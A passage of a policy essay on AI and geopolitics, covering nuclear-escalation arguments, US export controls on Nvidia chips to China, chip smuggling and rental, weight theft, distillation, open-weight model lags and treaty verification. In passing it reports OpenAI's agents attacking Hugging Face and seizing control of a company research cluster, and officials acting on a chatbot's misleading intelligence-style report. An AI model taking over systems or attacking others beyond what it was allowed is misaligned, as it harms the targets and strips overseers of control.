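The strategist Peter W. Singer replied to such studies in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He thinks that no government will let a machine decide on a nuclear strike. Political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and an elected leader who proposed it would soon be out of office. Dictators are even less willing to share power. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and there is no record of past nuclear wars for an AI system to learn from. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests published by the Chinese army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though this is weak evidence because an army would be unlikely to publicise such a project.

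He expects AI to make war more likely through what people do with it, and he describes three ways in which this could happen:

- **Arms racing.** China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, but leaders on both sides seem to think that falling behind in AI would mean losing everything. Each advance by one therefore frightens the other.
- **Miscalculation.** Governments can count ships and warheads, but it's much harder to judge how good a rival's AI is. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers and then far more missiles.
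- **Speed.** Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify and answer a nuclear attack. Manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI-enabled guidance, could cut this to less than ten.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke thought military AI was more likely to cause a global catastrophe through nuclear escalation than through swarms of autonomous weapons, which they considered too expensive to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction.

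Singer's argument gives most support to people who think that the race is the main danger. They argue first that fear of a rival makes governments move faster. Ynetnews reports that the American armed forces are adopting AI quickly partly because officials worry about falling behind China. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to remove barriers and make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff. These events give weaker support to their other premise, that moving faster makes AI less safe. An analyst might have trusted a chatbot without any such strategy, and OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack concerns training, impossible tasks and missed warnings more than pressure from China.

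Singer is probably right that leaders won't knowingly hand a nuclear decision to a machine, but AI can influence the decision earlier. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the American plan to link data from all the country's forces, which would use AI to help interpret incoming information, also covers nuclear command systems. Singer doubts that leaders would blindly follow an AI system's advice against their own judgement, but the officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship did not think they were following a chatbot's advice, because they were reading what looked like an ordinary intelligence report.

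## Whether AI can be kept out of hostile hands

If the danger lies in who controls AI, governments should keep it from hostile states, provided they can. A state can get advanced AI in four ways: buying or smuggling chips, making its own chips, copying another country's models, or using models that anyone can download or rent. American policy has focused on chips.

### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

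Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, partly because very few companies can make them. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced chips before the United States tightened controls, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Customs officers can also stop chips at a border, and inspectors can count the chips in a building.

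Online shops, banks and film studios want AI chips, whereas hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry wants enriched uranium. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

The number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability also keeps falling, which is why compute thresholds go out of date. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium-235, and the physics behind that figure doesn't change. A bomb-maker must also have physical possession of the uranium, while a developer in Shanghai can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia.

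### From the 2022 controls to the H200

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. It tightened the rules a year later and again in December 2024, when it also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

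Chips then became part of trade bargaining with China. Nvidia had designed a weakened chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. The Commerce Department blocked exports of the chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. By then Beijing opposed the sales, and Chinese officials told companies to stop buying the H20. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* put the number of chips left idle at 700,000.

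In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions, which include these:

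- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company shipped to American customers for use at home.
- An independent tester in the United States had to check the chips.
- The government would collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any. In early November CNA, citing unnamed sources, reported that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the latest quarter and was no longer shipping them. Nvidia did not explain why.

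The two reports are roughly consistent. CNA's figures imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, enough to supply six companies with 10,000 each.

Even 10,000 chips are useful. Suppose that an H200 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would then take to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which European law presumes a systemic risk.

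| Number of H200 chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 750 (roughly the limit on rented chips in an American rule of November 2026) | 13 months |
| 10,000 (reported deliveries to each of several Chinese companies) | 29 days |
| 75,000 (the American limit for each approved buyer) | 4 days |
| 600,000 (the stock in Hong Kong) | 12 hours |

Very large clusters are less efficient than this, and a frontier model now probably takes at least ten times as many operations. On these figures, a company with 10,000 chips could still train one in under ten months, and a company with its full allowance could do so in about six weeks.

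### Smuggled and rented chips

Three of CNA's sources said that small quantities of chips had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they gave no numbers. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for an H200 server, three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not let China buy. The Blackwell offers suggest that chips are getting past the controls, though they don't prove that any servers were delivered. The H200 price is harder to interpret, because Beijing's own import limits helped make that chip scarce.

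Some Chinese companies may have bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in enforcement before that, though officials dispute whether it existed.

Chinese companies probably gained more access to advanced AI chips through renting than through smuggling. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in the years after the export controls began, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in those countries.

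The Bureau moved to stop this on 16 November 2026 with a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 H200s, counted across linked data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because officials think buyers there are more likely than usual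 to pass chips on.

A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. If it linked the sites to train a single model, the rule would apply, so the threshold restricts training more than it restricts running finished models. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. This protects a huge civilian business, but the same chips could do other work, and American officials would struggle to check how they were being used in Johor.

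A court may also strike down the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. According to National Law Review, it now says that the older rules had prohibited such rentals since 2023, although companies have built data centres for them.

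China called the measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026), and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures.

### Chinese-made chips

The controls on chip-making equipment aim to stop China from making the chips it cannot buy. They seem to have worked better than the controls on the chips themselves. Nvidia's H200 chip is two generations behind the company's newest family, and CNA reported in November 2026 that Chinese alternatives had yet to match it.

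But a chip can be useful without matching Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported in late 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C had made significant progress, and that people increasingly saw Huawei's designs as serviceable. Chinese officials reportedly want companies to keep Nvidia chips mainly for training and run finished models on Chinese ones. A police force that wants to summarise telephone calls mostly needs to run models. It can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this uses more electricity.

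### Denying chips and selling them

Supporters of withholding compute from China argue that it is the part of AI China finds hardest to replace, so denying it preserves an American lead. In its November rule, the Bureau also argues that advanced models could help China's armed forces and spies improve their weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia will be slower to develop their own. Huang argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express.

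Beijing's behaviour complicates both sides' arguments. Chinese officials seem to agree with Huang that buying Nvidia's chips would make their country dependent, so they limited imports. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused the H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Nvidia cannot make China dependent on chips that Beijing turns away. But Chinese companies were willing to order large numbers of Nvidia chips when their government let them, which suggests they are short of good ones, as supporters of denial would hope.

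While chips are scarce, the argument about money is weaker than it looks. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue in 2027. But Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect the company's total revenue because it had such a large backlog of orders for its newest chips. If she is right, sales to China mostly replace sales to other customers. They would matter more to American companies in a year when supply exceeded demand.

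Trump seems to want neither to deny China advanced chips permanently nor to sell them freely. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested in November that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Selling them later would keep China a step behind and still bring in money. But China would eventually get every chip, so the policy's value depends on how useful the delay is.

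### Stolen weights and distillation

A state that steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. The weights of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If a secret American model were the same size, a spy could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in about three and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about two weeks, giving its security staff a much better chance of noticing.

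The main defence against theft is the developer's own security, which can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters. A foreign intelligence service might be able to do the same. It would have no reason to announce a theft, and the victim might never find out, so public records are a poor guide to how often thefts happen.

Distillation uses only the stronger model's answers, so it doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba, or about 1.6 million a day. Developers can limit how much each customer uses, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. But someone copying a model can spread questions over many accounts or buy access through a reseller, and developers can't easily stop customers from saving the answers they buy.

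The law offers little help. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, so developers allege breaches of their terms of service instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. A contract claim is unlikely to worry a company in Hangzhou that has its government's support. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia published a letter against restricting open models, which 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed by that weekend.

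Copiers can distill only a model they can reach, so if a developer keeps its best model for internal use, they cannot copy it. Distillation can shorten China's lag, but it seems unlikely to put China ahead on its own. Stealing weights could do more, since the thief would get the unreleased model itself.

### Open-weight models and ordinary accounts

No government controls who downloads an open-weight model after its developer has published it. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so Washington cannot keep them from Iran or Russia by regulating American companies or by forbidding Americans to use them.

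A user still needs hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips in its set-up for serving Kimi K3. At October asking prices in China, 64 H200 chips in eight servers would cost about $7 million. A government can afford that, even if it has to pay smugglers. A militia might settle for a model that runs on a single server. By Mozilla's figures, the best of those scored ten points below the leading model on a common index of model ability. Export controls on chips may therefore do more to keep open-weight models from small armed groups than from states.

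Open-weight models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to get help from closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. According to @IT, it then used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A US ban on Chinese models would have denied that option to Hugging Face, an American company.

Renting a model from its developer is easier than running an open-weight one, but it lets the developer block whole countries, check identities and refuse requests. Users in Iran and Yemen still got round such measures to reach Claude. If developers block them more effectively, some will probably move to open-weight models.

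### How far behind the open models are

The lag of open-weight models behind proprietary ones shows how soon almost any state can have what the leading American companies have now. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months in September 2026, close to an estimate of about four months by the research group Epoch AI. The lag appears to be longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch later put it at six to seven months, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The newest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December 2026.

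Three months is a short lag for a country whose chips are at least two generations behind. Rented and smuggled chips, distillation and skilled engineers may all have contributed, and nobody has separated their effects. The controls may still have partly worked, since the lag might have been shorter or zero without them.

These figures depend heavily on the tests behind them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring all models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. An open-weight model can catch up on last year's tests and still be well behind on newer work. Mozilla also campaigns for open models and has described its report as partly advocacy. The figures could also understate Chinese capability, because a Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't published.

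### What a lead of months is worth

Mozilla rates a model by the length of task it can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so an open model 4.4 months behind can complete tasks roughly 57% as long (2^(−4.4/5.5) ≈ 0.57). If the best closed model can complete a task that takes a specialist ten hours, the open one can complete a task that takes nearly six.

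Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is doubtful, because open models improve partly by learning from closed ones, which gets harder as there is less left to copy.

The value of a lead also depends on what the hostile state wants to do. A government that wants to watch its own citizens only needs a model that is good enough, so a four-month American lead does almost nothing to protect them. The lead matters far more in hacking, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies start using a new model to find flaws as soon as it exists, and that the owners of vulnerable computers repair half of the remaining flaws every three months.

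| Head start for defenders | Computers still vulnerable when the attacker gets an equal model |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 40% |
| 7 months | 20% |
| 12 months | 6% |

On these assumptions, an extra three months halves the number of targets. But the lead helps only if the developer gives defenders early access and they install the repairs, so a seven-month lead doesn't help a hospital that hasn't updated its software for five years.

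A lead of months only postpones the problem when there is no quick defence against a dangerous ability, such as help with a biological weapon. A lead would be most valuable if self-improving AI made it permanent, as Amodei has suggested it might.

### What export law can do about models

Governments could in principle control models directly, as they control blueprints. Export law treats AI models, algorithms and training data as either "software" or "technology", according to Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at SIPRI. A government can control software that is on its export control list, or that was specially designed or modified to develop, make or use a listed item. It can control technology required for a listed item to reach the performance that puts it on the list. It can also block exports of unlisted items for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country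 under a United Nations arms embargo.

These tests work fairly well for narrow systems. If a company trains a model on its own labelled radar data to guide a missile, the model is plainly designed for that missile. The tests work badly for a general-purpose model, because nobody designed it specially for any weapon, even if it could help with dozens. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet the tests. Open-weight models are mostly exempt as well, because export law generally has the same public-domain exemption as the missile rules.

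Enforcement is also difficult because a model crosses a border as a file and no customs officer sees it. Brockmann writes that investigators would need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers may not realise that sharing a model with a colleague abroad counts as exporting it.

He suggests that governments say more clearly which uses of AI, such as fully autonomous weapons, should require a licence, and add particular technologies such as facial recognition to the lists. This would help most against sales of surveillance and weapons software to abusive governments. It would do little about the general-purpose models that China makes itself.

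The AI Diffusion Rule briefly gave the United States a control on certain model weights, category 4E091. The government never enforced the rule, and its November 2026 replacement removed the category, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both report. American policy now restricts the chips needed to train a model more tightly than the finished model. This is like controlling the machine tools used to make a missile more tightly than the missile, though chips, unlike weights, can be found by a border guard.

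### Checking an agreement

If denial only delays a rival, governments may want an agreement that limits what everyone builds, and each would need to check that the others were keeping it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how inspectors did this for nuclear weapons. Under the non-proliferation system, states declare where their nuclear material is and how much they have. Inspectors then visit, measure the material and watch the sites. To find secret sites, they rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies.

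According to Baker, the strongest versions of these systems have had no known major failures, but the weaker versions before them had some. Early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

For AI, Baker proposes counting chips instead of uranium and limiting the first agreements to training runs that use very large numbers of specialised chips. States would declare their data centres, and mechanisms built into the chips would help inspectors confirm that a training run followed the rules without revealing the developer's data or code. One possible rule would require developers to stop training if a model's hacking ability reached an agreed level on an objective test. Baker estimates that direct inspection costs could be similar to or lower than those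 of nuclear inspection, although engineers would first have to develop the chip mechanisms.

His other main recommendation is to start with a limited system and expand it. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. By this reasoning, Washington and Beijing could begin by declaring their largest data centres to each other, which satellites can mostly see anyway.

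Baker's approach depends on knowing where the chips are, and smuggling makes that harder. A licensed sale leaves a record of the buyer, but a server that reached Shenzhen through three intermediaries is probably uncounted. Chips designed and made in China would include a verification mechanism only if Beijing agreed to it. Strictly denying China chips may therefore make a later agreement harder to verify, because it pushes Chinese developers towards chips that outsiders can't trace.

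Inspectors who counted chips would also learn little about a model once its training had finished. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model at a site too small for inspectors to notice, whereas a warhead stays in the silo where they counted it.
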